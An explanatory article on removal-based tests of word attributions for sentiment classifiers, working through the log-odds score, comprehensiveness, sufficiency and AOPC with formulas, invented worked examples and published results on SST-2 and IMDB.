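# Log-odds and word-deletion tests of word attributions in sentiment classifiers

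## Word attributions and the idea of testing them by removing words

A sentiment classifier is a program that takes a text, such as a film review, and returns a probability for each of a few classes, usually "positive" and "negative". A word attribution is a set of scores, one per word, for how much each word contributed to that output. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) calls words that push towards the predicted class evidence and words that push against it counter-evidence. Developers use attributions to find faults in a classifier and to decide whether to trust a prediction. Dozens of methods produce attributions, the methods often disagree, and there are no known correct scores to check them against. Researchers therefore usually test an attribution by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how much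 the classifier's output changes.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" a probability of 0.08 for "positive" and 0.92 for "negative", and so predicts "negative". (The review is real, but the probabilities are invented.) An attribution that gave "routine" the highest score, "mostly" a lower one and "pleasing" a score below zero would look sensible, but it might not reflect how the classifier made its prediction.

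### How a classifier gets from words to a probability

Most of the classifiers in this literature are fine-tuned transformers, which are pretrained language models trained further on labelled examples of one task. The standard example is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). DistilBERT is a smaller model distilled from BERT, and RoBERTa is a close relative with a revised training recipe.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in BERT has 30,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while other words are split into subwords. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "ing", with a mark on "ing" to show that it continues a word. An attribution method therefore often produces scores for tokens, and whoever runs it has to combine the scores of a word's tokens into one score for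 the word.

Each token has an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two main BERT models, to which the model adds a vector for the token's position. Twelve layers then update these vectors, mixing information between tokens. BERT also places a special classification token in front of every text. The final vector at that position stands for the whole text, and a small matrix of weights converts it into one number per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

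$$p(c) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 1.6 for "negative" and −0.9 for "positive" give the probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08 above. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, and they change little once the gap is large. Widening it from 5 to 10 raises the probability of the class with the higher logit only from 0.993 to 0.99995.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained the model to predict them from the rest. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. In fine-tuning, they added output weights for the task and adjusted all the parameters on labelled examples. The mask token does not appear in fine-tuning, a mismatch they acknowledged. Another special token, the pad token, fills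 out short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. Both special tokens matter for removal tests because a removed word often has to be replaced with something.

### Three families of attribution method

Gradient methods start from the rate at which the output changes as one nudges the numbers in an embedding. The simplest, gradient times input, multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for the word. In a linear model that is just coefficient times feature value, which is exactly what one would want. In a neural network it can fail badly where the output has flattened. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input receives no credit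 for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from an uninformative input $x'$, the attribution baseline, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class, $i$ is one dimension of one embedding, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full text. A word's score is the sum of the values for each dimension of its embedding. All the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, which is useful for checking the arithmetic. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding steps if the scores don't add up to approximately $F(x) - F(x')$.

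For text, they recommend an attribution baseline of all-zero embeddings. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, instead use the embedding of the pad token. They also replace the straight path with a bent one, because points on a straight line between two embeddings may lie far from any real word. The choice of baseline can change the attributions, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a half. From (1, 0), it gives nothing to $x_1$ and everything to $x_2$. Both results are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines. The attribution baseline, which is used to compute the scores, is easy to confuse with the replacement token, which a removal test puts in place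 of a removed word to evaluate those scores. The two have different roles even when both are the pad token.

Perturbation methods change the text and watch the output. Leave-one-out removes each word in turn and scores it by the fall in probability. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied a version of this to recurrent networks, an older design, and "pleasing" in the review above scored −0.84: the network did better at predicting the review's label without it. Leave-one-out has a blind spot for redundancy. If "dull" and "lifeless" would each be enough for a negative verdict, removing either alone changes nothing and both score zero. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random sets of words instead, runs the classifier on each shortened text, and fits a linear model to the results,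 with more weight on the versions closest to the original. The coefficients are the scores. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, builds on the Shapley value of cooperative game theory, which averages a word's effect over every set $S$ of the other words:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

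$N$ is the set of all $M$ words, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. Shapley values would split the credit evenly between "dull" and "lifeless". Computing them exactly requires the output for every subset of words, and a seven-word review has 128 subsets while a 19-word review has 524,288. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets, using a weighted regression much like LIME's but with different weights.

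The remaining family of methods uses the network's internal structure. Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer that set how much each token's vector draws on the others, and they can be used directly as scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares eight methods, including one that uses attention weights from the last layer alone. But words also affect the output by other routes, an objection Sundararajan and colleagues raised early for recurrent networks with attention. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit of the class and passes it back through the layers to the words, keeping the total the same from layer to layer. DeepLIFT passes back the difference between that logit and the logit for a reference input. Although LRP and DeepLIFT are meant to explain the output, both can assign different scores to two networks that give identical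 outputs for every possible input.

The methods compute different things, so their results differ. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They argue that choosing between conflicting attributions by picking the one that looks most reasonable confuses the two properties.

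An attribution can be informative about a classifier without seeming plausible to a reader, and vice versa. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, yet for one post LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with religion. The explanation was still informative about the classifier, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader who judged the explanation by its plausibility would have rejected it, even though the problem was in the data.

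The opposite case, a convincing explanation that is inaccurate, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program works. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the type of highlight would show them whether the classifier was right, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the classifier works.

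They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgement or labels that people supplied. This rules out scoring an attribution by its overlap with the words that annotators marked as important, a common way of measuring plausibility. It is also a good reason for removal tests to track the predicted class rather than the correct one, since an attribution should explain mistakes too. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always fail on some input, and the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model and task. Both the distinction and the idea of degrees are still used, for instance in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

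### The reasoning behind the removal test

Removal tests give faithfulness a measurable form, which a definition in terms of the model's "true reasoning process" lacks. They treat an attribution as a prediction. If the top-ranked words mattered to the classifier, removing them should change its output; if they did not, the output should stay roughly the same. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trace the idea in text classification to work from 2016 that deleted words gradually, in order of relevance, and checked how the classifier's confidence fell. By 2024 nearly every method of evaluating faithfulness altered the input in some such way, according to *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024).

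In the running example, one attribution ranks "routine" first and another ranks "an" first. Suppose that removing "routine" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.92 to 0.55, while removing "an" lowers it only to 0.91. The first attribution then does better on the test. Averaging these changes over many reviews gives one number for each attribution method. The change is often measured in log probability, and the result is called the log-odds score. The test requires no human annotation and works with any classifier that returns probabilities, which probably explains much of its popularity.

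Inferring faithfulness from that number assumes that the output changed only because evidence was removed. But removing "routine" leaves "an intermittently pleasing but mostly effort", which nobody would write, and part of the fall to 0.55 might be a reaction to the broken text. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could think of no empirical test that separated the side effects of altering the data from a misbehaving model or a bad attribution, and they turned to mathematical axioms instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution has to predict the effect of an intervention on the model, and the intervention has to be of a kind that the model's training covered.

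These tests also assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and list it as one that such tests rely on, without endorsing it. The assumption fails when "dull" and "lifeless" are each enough for a negative prediction. An attribution that correctly gives both words a high score will look wrong if the test removes only one of them, because the other keeps the prediction negative.

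Leave-one-out also has an advantage in word-deletion tests. Its top word is by construction the one whose removal lowers the probability most, so no other method can score higher when a test removes a single word in the same way. This advantage may not hold when the test removes several words at once, but a perturbation method's good score partly reflects that the method and the test perform the same operation.

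### SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes

Published removal tests repeatedly use three collections of English film reviews, all labelled positive or negative. The sizes below come from Sanyal and Ren, and the lengths come from samples that Edin and colleagues drew.

| Dataset | Texts | Size | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | single sentences | 6,920 training, 872 development, 1,821 test | 19 words |
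| IMDB | whole reviews | 25,000 training, 25,000 test | 132 words |
| Rotten Tomatoes | single sentences | 5,331 positive, 5,331 negative | similar to SST-2 |

SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes collection, so agreement between results on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes is weaker confirmation than it appears. SST-2 also circulates in two forms. The one in GLUE, a widely used set of language tasks, has about 67,000 training examples because it counts labelled phrases as well as whole sentences. Its test labels are not public, so Edin and colleagues used the validation set. Two papers that report results on "SST-2" may therefore have scored different texts, which is worth checking before comparing them.

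The IMDB figure is too low for the full dataset because Edin and colleagues left out reviews longer than 512 tokens, the most their models could process. Even without those reviews, a test that removes the top 20% of words takes about four words out of the median SST-2 sentence and about 26 out of the median IMDB review.

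## Calculating the log-odds score

The log-odds score reduces a removal test to one number for a whole dataset. The steps are:

1. Run the classifier on the full text. Record the class it predicts and the probability of that class.
2. Compute the attribution for that class and rank the words from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Replace the top k% of the words, usually 20%, with a replacement token such as the pad token.
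4. Run the classifier on the altered text and record the new probability of the class from step 1, even if the classifier now prefers another class.
5. Divide the new probability by the old one and take the logarithm.
6. Do the same for every text and average the results.

Sanyal and Ren print the formula as

$$\text{log-odds}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(\hat{y}\mid x_i^{(k)})}{p(\hat{y}\mid x_i)}$$

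where $N$ is the number of texts, $x_i$ is one text, $x_i^{(k)}$ is the same text with its top k% of words replaced, and $\hat{y}$ is the class predicted for the full text.

In the seven-word running example, 20% is 1.4 words, which rounds to one. The review contributes log(0.55/0.92) = −0.51 when "routine" is replaced and −0.01 when "an" is replaced. A value of zero means no change, −0.69 means the probability halved, and −2.30 means it fell to a tenth of its original value.

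The score uses natural logarithms. The formula does not specify a base, and base-10 logarithms would shrink every score by a factor of 2.3, so it is worth checking the code before comparing scores from two sources. Computing log probabilities directly from the logits is also safer, because a probability that rounds to zero has no logarithm, and code that adds a small constant to avoid the error sets an arbitrary lower limit on the score.

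### From erased pixels to padded words

The name "log-odds score" comes from work on images. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* and compared it with other attribution methods on a network they trained to recognise handwritten digits. They used each method's scores to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For every pixel, they subtracted its score for the target class from its score for the original class. They then erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), starting with the largest difference and skipping any pixel whose difference was not positive. They measured success by the change in the log-odds between the two classes.

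For a softmax classifier, the log-odds between two classes have a simple form. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(c_o)}{p(c_t)} = z_{c_o} - z_{c_t}$$

Here $c_o$ is the original class and $c_t$ the target. Shrikumar and colleagues were therefore measuring how far the gap between two logits moved.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, applied the measure to text. They tested two fast approximations of the Shapley value on IMDB reviews, news articles and questions from Yahoo! Answers, using convolutional and recurrent networks. For 1,000 test texts, they replaced the top-ranked words with zero padding and plotted the average "log-odds score of the predicted class" against the percentage of words masked. They cited the DeepLIFT paper for the metric but described it only in words. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical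 Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, gave the formula above in almost the same notation and applied it to SST-2 and IMDB. The score is also implemented in time_interpret, a Python library for explaining predictions about time series. Its log-odds function replaces the top 20% of the input with zeros by default and cites the DeepLIFT paper.

The text version kept the name and the 20% but dropped the target class. The test replaces the top k% of words whatever the sign of their scores, so in a review with little evidence for the predicted class, it may also replace words that count against that class. Most later papers also give a single mean, whereas Shrikumar and colleagues showed the spread of results with boxplots for 1,000 images.

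### A ratio of probabilities, not of odds

The largest change is that the text score uses probabilities instead of odds. In statistics, the odds of an outcome are $p/(1-p)$. *Odds, logs and log odds* gives the example of a sample in which 92 of 100 adults have had a vaccine. The probability is 0.92 and the odds are 0.92/0.08 = 11.5, which it interprets as vaccination being 11.5 times more likely than its absence. The formula for the text score is a ratio of probabilities with no $1-p$ term, so "log-probability ratio" would be a more accurate name.

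Writing $p$ for the probability before replacement and $p'$ for the probability after it, the change in the true log-odds is

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} - \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p'}{p} + \log\frac{1-p}{1-p'}$$

The log-odds score averages only the first term on the right. It omits the second, which is often larger for a confident classifier. When the "routine" review goes from 0.92 to 0.55, the first term is −0.51 and the second is −1.73, so the true log-odds fall by 2.24. With only two classes, the true log-odds equal the gap between the two logits. The DeepLIFT measure, applied to a sentiment classifier, would therefore have given a change of 2.24, compared with 0.51 for the text score.

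The log-probability ratio is a sensible thing to measure in its own right. Chen, Song and colleagues point out that, in coding theory, the negative base-2 log probability of an outcome is the number of bits needed to encode it. On this reading, the score with its sign reversed is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the classifier's original prediction once the top-ranked words are missing. But the score isn't a change in log-odds, and it behaves differently, as the examples below show.

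### Which direction counts as better

Under the formula, a fall in probability gives a negative number, and a more negative number counts as better. The usual description in words is harder to follow because it doesn't specify the order of subtraction. Sanyal and Ren define the score as the average "difference of the negative logarithmic probabilities" before and after masking, and Chen, Zheng and Ji use the same phrase with small variations. To match the formula, one has to subtract the value after masking from the value before. Most readers would do the reverse and get the opposite sign, since the negative log probability rises when the probability falls. For the "routine" review, it rises from 0.08 to 0.60, so they would get +0.51 instead of −0.51.

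The ambiguity matters most where the wording appears without the formula. The time_interpret documentation describes the average difference in negative log probability "when removing" the top features and adds "Lower is better". Someone who wrote their own function from that description could easily compute a positive number, look for the lowest, and prefer the attribution whose top words mattered least. The original measure adds to the confusion because higher is better for it. Shrikumar and colleagues plotted the increase in the log-odds of the target class over the original class.

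To check the sign convention in any piece of code, one can replace a word that obviously drives a confident prediction and confirm that the function returns a negative number. In tables of negative scores, "lower" means more negative, so −1.2 is better than −0.5 despite its larger magnitude.

### Three reviews

A small invented example illustrates how the score behaves. Suppose a classifier is confident about three reviews, and replacing the top 20% of the words affects the first slightly, the second moderately and the third drastically.

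| | Before | After | Log ratio | Fall in probability | Change in true log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −1.65 |
| Second review | 0.98 | 0.60 | −0.49 | 0.38 | −3.49 |
| Third review | 0.97 | 0.01 | −4.57 | 0.96 | −8.07 |
| Mean | | | −1.70 | 0.46 | −4.40 |
| Median | | | −0.49 | 0.38 | −3.49 |
| Third review's share of the total | | | 90% | 70% | 61% |

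The log-odds score for this dataset is −1.70. The average fall in probability, on which a related measure called comprehensiveness is based, is 0.46. Both means depend heavily on the third review, but it has a much larger effect on the log-odds score, accounting for 90% of it. Raising $e$ to the power of the score gives 0.18, the geometric mean of the three ratios, so on average the probability fell to 18% of its original value. That average describes none of the three reviews well, since the first kept 96% of its probability, the second 61% and the third 1%.

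### Why a few collapses can dominate

A probability cannot fall by more than one, but its logarithm has no lower limit. If the third review's probability had fallen to 0.001 instead of 0.01, the log-odds score would have been −2.47 instead of −1.70, while the average fall in probability would have stayed at 0.46. This difference in the score has no practical importance, because in both cases the classifier is nearly certain of the opposite class.

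Positive contributions are tightly limited because the new probability can't exceed one. A review that started at 0.97 can contribute at most +0.03, and no review in a two-class task can contribute more than +0.69. When predictions are already confident, the score therefore barely penalizes an attribution that mistakes counter-evidence for evidence, even though replacing its top words makes the classifier more confident.

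With a realistic number of texts, a single collapse has little effect on the score. In the SST-2 test set of 1,821 sentences, one sentence whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.001 moves the score by less than 0.004. But if 5% of the sentences fell that far and the rest did not change, the score would be −0.34, which could be mistaken for a modest effect across the whole dataset.

A second invented example shows how this can change which attribution scores better. A classifier gives each of ten reviews a probability of 0.99. Replacing the top words of attribution A lowers all ten probabilities to 0.60. Replacing those of attribution B lowers one probability to 0.001 and leaves the other nine unchanged. A scores −0.50 and B scores −0.69, so B does better, even though its top words affected only one review. A does better by the average fall in probability, which is 0.39 for A and 0.10 for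 B.

Published results contain reversals of this kind. Chen, Zheng and Ji tested attributions for BERT on 2,000 IMDB reviews. Leave-one-out did better on the average fall in probability, at 0.335 against 0.223 for Kernel SHAP, but Kernel SHAP did better on the log-odds score, at −0.917 against −0.849. This pattern would appear if, under Kernel SHAP, the probability fell close to zero on a small number of reviews. But they deleted the words to measure the fall in probability and replaced them with the pad token to calculate the log-odds score, and that difference alone might explain the reversal.

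Some of their other figures suggest that the difference was not trivial. For leave-one-out on SST-2 with a recurrent network, they report an average fall of 0.441 and a log-odds score of −0.443. An average of logarithms can't be higher than the logarithm of the average, so an average fall of 0.441 implies a score of about −0.58 or lower, assuming natural logarithms, the same altered texts and few reviews whose probability rose. The reported score is higher than that, so at least one of these assumptions must be false, and the altered texts did in fact differ. The same calculation can be used to check other published pairs of these measures.

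### Why the score barely moves near a probability of one

The first of the three reviews shows the opposite problem, a large change in the logits that barely affects the probability. Replacing the words lowered the probability only from 0.99 to 0.95, a log ratio of −0.04, but it shrank the gap between the logits from 4.60 to 2.94. The replaced words had therefore supplied over a third of the classifier's margin.

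Calculus makes the pattern exact. With two classes and a logit gap $g$ in favour of the predicted class, the probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, and the three quantities respond to a small change in the gap as follows:

$$\frac{d\log p}{dg} = 1-p \qquad \frac{dp}{dg} = p(1-p) \qquad \frac{d}{dg}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1$$

At a probability of 0.99, a small change in the gap changes the log probability by about a hundredth as much. At 0.5 it changes it by half as much, and at 0.01 by nearly as much. The log-odds score is therefore almost flat while the classifier remains confident and becomes steep after the prediction has flipped. The plain probability is flat at both ends, so the average fall in probability is also insensitive while the classifier is confident, but it is not steep at low probabilities. A given change in the gap changes the true log-odds by the same amount at every probability.

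The same change in the gap can produce very different log ratios. If replacing words narrows the gap from 10 to 5, the log ratio is −0.007. If it moves the gap from 0 to −5, the log ratio is −4.31, more than 600 times as large. A long review with many signs of the same sentiment is likely to stay in the flat region, so removing a fifth of its words may take away much of the evidence and still leave the classifier almost certain. A score near zero can therefore mean that the words selected using the attribution were unimportant, or that they were important but enough other important words remained.

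Shrikumar and colleagues encountered the same flatness when computing attributions, and their reasoning also applies to the test. They considered an output that is a sigmoid, the two-class version of the softmax, of the sum of two inputs. With both inputs at zero, the output is 0.5. If the first input is 50 and the second is 0, the output is practically 1, and the first input receives the whole increase of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still practically 1 and each receives 0.25, so the first input's attribution halves even though its value has doubled. They therefore computed attributions for the logit instead of the probability. For classifiers with several classes, they also subtracted the mean contribution over all classes, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

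### The effect of calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.9 are correct. A common correction for an overconfident classifier is to divide all its logits by a constant. This doesn't change its predictions, because the order of the logits stays the same, but it changes the log-odds score.

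Halving the logits in the three-review example changes the probabilities from 0.99 to 0.91, 0.95 to 0.81, 0.97 to 0.85, and 0.01 to 0.09. The log-odds score goes from −1.70 to −0.94. An overconfident classifier can therefore score much better than a corrected copy of itself, even when the test replaces the same words.

This can change the ranking of attributions even for a single classifier. The table shows the same correction applied to attributions A and B, with the same words replaced as before.

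| | Attribution A | Attribution B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds score | −0.50 | −0.69 | B |
| Log-odds score with halved logits | −0.50 | −0.34 | A |
| Mean change in true log-odds | −4.19 | −1.15 | A |
| The same with halved logits | −2.09 | −0.58 | A |

Attribution B led because of one extreme probability, which the correction made less extreme. The true log-odds also depend on calibration, but with two classes, halving the logits halves every change in log-odds, so the order of the attributions and the ratio between their scores stay the same.

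### Medians and true log-odds as alternatives

The simplest remedy for collapses is to report the median log ratio next to the mean. In the three-review example the median is −0.49, and it would stay there however far the third review's log ratio fell. For attributions A and B the medians are −0.50 and 0, which reflects what happened to a typical review. But the median doesn't show how many reviews collapsed if fewer than half did. If one attribution overturns 40% of the predictions and another overturns 5%, and the predictions for the remaining reviews hardly change, both medians will be close to zero. On a dataset where the classifier is nearly always confident, medians may not distinguish any of the attributions. Boxplots like those of Shrikumar and colleagues show the spread as well as the median.

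Averaging the change in the true log-odds avoids the flatness at probabilities near one. With two classes, the log-odds is the difference between the logits. With more than two, one can either take the log of $p/(1-p)$, which compares the predicted class with all the others together, or follow the DeepLIFT paper and compare two particular classes. Either way, logits are better than stored probabilities, because rounding a probability to 1.000 discards information needed for the calculation.

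True log-odds also have drawbacks. They have no limit in either direction, and the third review still supplies 61% of the total in the example. They also give weight to changes that make no difference to anyone who uses the classifier. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.99 changes the true log-odds by −4.62, more than the −3.49 for a fall from 0.98 to 0.60, although the first leaves the classifier practically certain and the second leaves it close to undecided. It seems right to count both changes in full if the test is meant to measure how much evidence the words carried inside the classifier, but the fall in probability is a better measure of how much they mattered to the verdict. The log-odds score follows the fall in probability while the classifier is confident and the logits once it has changed its prediction, so it does not measure either consistently. Its main advantage is that many published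 results use it. Anyone who saves the logits for each text before and after the replacement can calculate all of these measures from the same run.

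## Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

The log-odds score needs only two runs of the classifier per text. With a few more runs, one can plot the output as words are deleted one by one, test how well the top-ranked words alone reproduce the prediction, or count how many words must be deleted before the prediction changes. These scores measure somewhat different things, and they can rank the same two attributions differently.

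### Accuracy curves

An early deletion test on text measured only the classifier's accuracy, not its probabilities. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, trained a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics with 80% accuracy. They scored each word with LRP and with sensitivity analysis. LRP scores are positive for words that support a topic and negative for words that count against it. Sensitivity analysis takes the squared length of the gradient for the word's vector, so its scores are never negative. They deleted a word by setting its vector to zero, and used the 4,963 test posts that had at least 100 tokens.

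On posts that the network had classified correctly, accuracy starts at 100%. They deleted words from these posts in descending order of score for the true topic, and counted a steep fall in accuracy as good. On posts that the network had classified wrongly, accuracy starts at zero. They deleted words from these posts in ascending order of the same score, and counted a steep rise as good, because removing the words that counted against the true topic should correct the network's predictions. As a control, they also deleted words in random order and averaged ten runs.

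LRP gave the steepest curve in both experiments. Sensitivity analysis beat random deletion on correctly classified posts but did worse than random on misclassified ones. A squared gradient near zero indicates that a word has little influence, not that it counts against the topic, so deleting the lowest-ranked words first mostly removes filler.

The same group extended the work in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), deleting up to 50 words per post and adding an experiment on mistakes. They again took the misclassified posts, scored each word's relevance to the wrong topic the network had chosen, and deleted the highest-scoring words. Accuracy rose fastest with LRP, so LRP had identified words behind the errors. They also compared networks whose filters covered one, two or three consecutive words. Accuracy on the correctly classified posts fell faster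 for the networks with wider filters, presumably because deleting a word also disrupts the phrase around it.

These experiments favour signed scores over unsigned gradient magnitudes, but LRP and sensitivity analysis differ in more than sign. LRP divides up the output, while sensitivity analysis measures how steeply the output changes nearby. Gradient times input, which is signed, would have made a cleaner comparison. There is still good reason not to rank words by absolute value in a removal test, because the top-ranked words mix evidence for and against a class, and the effects of removing them partly cancel out.

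A single text can dominate the log-odds score but not an accuracy curve, where each text counts only as right or wrong. An accuracy curve also tests the bottom of the ranking, which the log-odds score leaves out. But it requires correct labels, and it misses any loss of confidence that doesn't change the prediction.

### The area over the perturbation curve

Comparing many attributions is easier with one number than with a plot of curves. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed such a number for heatmaps, which are attributions for the parts of an image. They replaced small squares of the image with random pixels, starting with the most relevant square, and recorded the classifier's output after each step. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall over all steps:

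$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the full input, $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, $f$ is the output for the class being explained, and the angle brackets stand for an average over the dataset. For text, each step usually removes one word. A higher AOPC is better.

The table uses invented probabilities for the predicted class, "positive", on the eight-word review "a superb cast and a truly brilliant script". It lists the words in the order the attribution ranks them. The last column gives the probability when the classifier sees only the words removed so far.

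| Words removed | Latest word | Probability without them | Fall | Probability with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.97 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | superb | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 2 | brilliant | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 3 | truly | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 4 | cast | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| 5 | script | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 6 | and | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 7 | a | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 8 | a | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

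The falls add up to 3.78, and dividing by nine gives an AOPC of 0.42.

What AOPC adds is sensitivity to the order of the words. Write $d_j$ for the further fall caused by the $j$th removal. Since a removed word stays out for all later steps, its effect counts again at each of them:

$$\text{AOPC} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{L-j+1}{L+1}\, d_j$$

With eight steps, the fall at the first removal has a weight of 8/9 and the fall at the last has a weight of 1/9. Every attribution ends with the same empty text and the same total fall of 0.57, so attributions differ only in when the probability falls. If an attribution had ranked "brilliant" last and the probability had stayed at 0.95 until that word was removed, the AOPC would have been 0.08.

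Results depend on where removal stops, so an AOPC over the first fifth of a review is not comparable with one over the whole review. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, which covered 15.7% of the image. The highest and lowest AOPC a ranking can reach also vary between classifiers. Samek and colleagues plotted their results relative to a random order, and the gradient-based heatmaps scored below random on one of their three image collections.

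### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most common alternatives to the log-odds score come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. A set of words offered as the explanation of a prediction is called a rationale. For a word attribution, the rationale $r_k$ consists of the top k% of the words. The two scores for one text are

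$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x \setminus r_k)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid r_k)$$

where $x \setminus r_k$ is the text without the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top-ranked words go, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, and lower is better. In the example, 20% of eight words is 1.6, which rounds to two. Removing "superb" and "brilliant" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.45, and keeping only those two gives a sufficiency of −0.01. A negative sufficiency means that the classifier is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text.

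Signs also need checking for these metrics, because Sanyal and Ren's printed formula for comprehensiveness has the opposite sign to the scores in their tables. The formula subtracts the probability before removal from the probability after it.

Comprehensiveness uses the same two model runs as the log-odds score but subtracts the probabilities, so a few that fall close to zero affect it less. Sufficiency adds information because it removes the low-ranked words instead. If both measures remove words in the same way, the sufficiency of a set of words equals the comprehensiveness of all the other words, so a good sufficiency score means that the low-ranked words can be removed without lowering the probability much. Sufficiency also removes far more words, four fifths of them at 20%.

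Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two scores can rank attributions in opposite orders, using a model with four features. The model's output is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and is 1 for the full input. One attribution ranks features 2 and 3 highest. Removing them leaves an output of 0.25, and keeping only them gives 0.35. Another attribution ranks features 3 and 4 highest. Removing them leaves 0.05, and keeping only them gives 0.30. The second attribution therefore scores better on comprehensiveness (0.95 against 0.75) but worse on sufficiency (0.70 against 0.65, where lower is better). The model is well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

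Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing a measure means choosing what the explanation is taken to show. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depended on certain words, and sufficiency tests whether those words were enough to produce it. An attribution is often supposed to show both, which is a reason to report both scores.

DeYoung and colleagues found a small disagreement of this kind on 200 long film reviews. Their classifier combined BERT with a recurrent layer, and they averaged each score over several values of k.

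| Source of word scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

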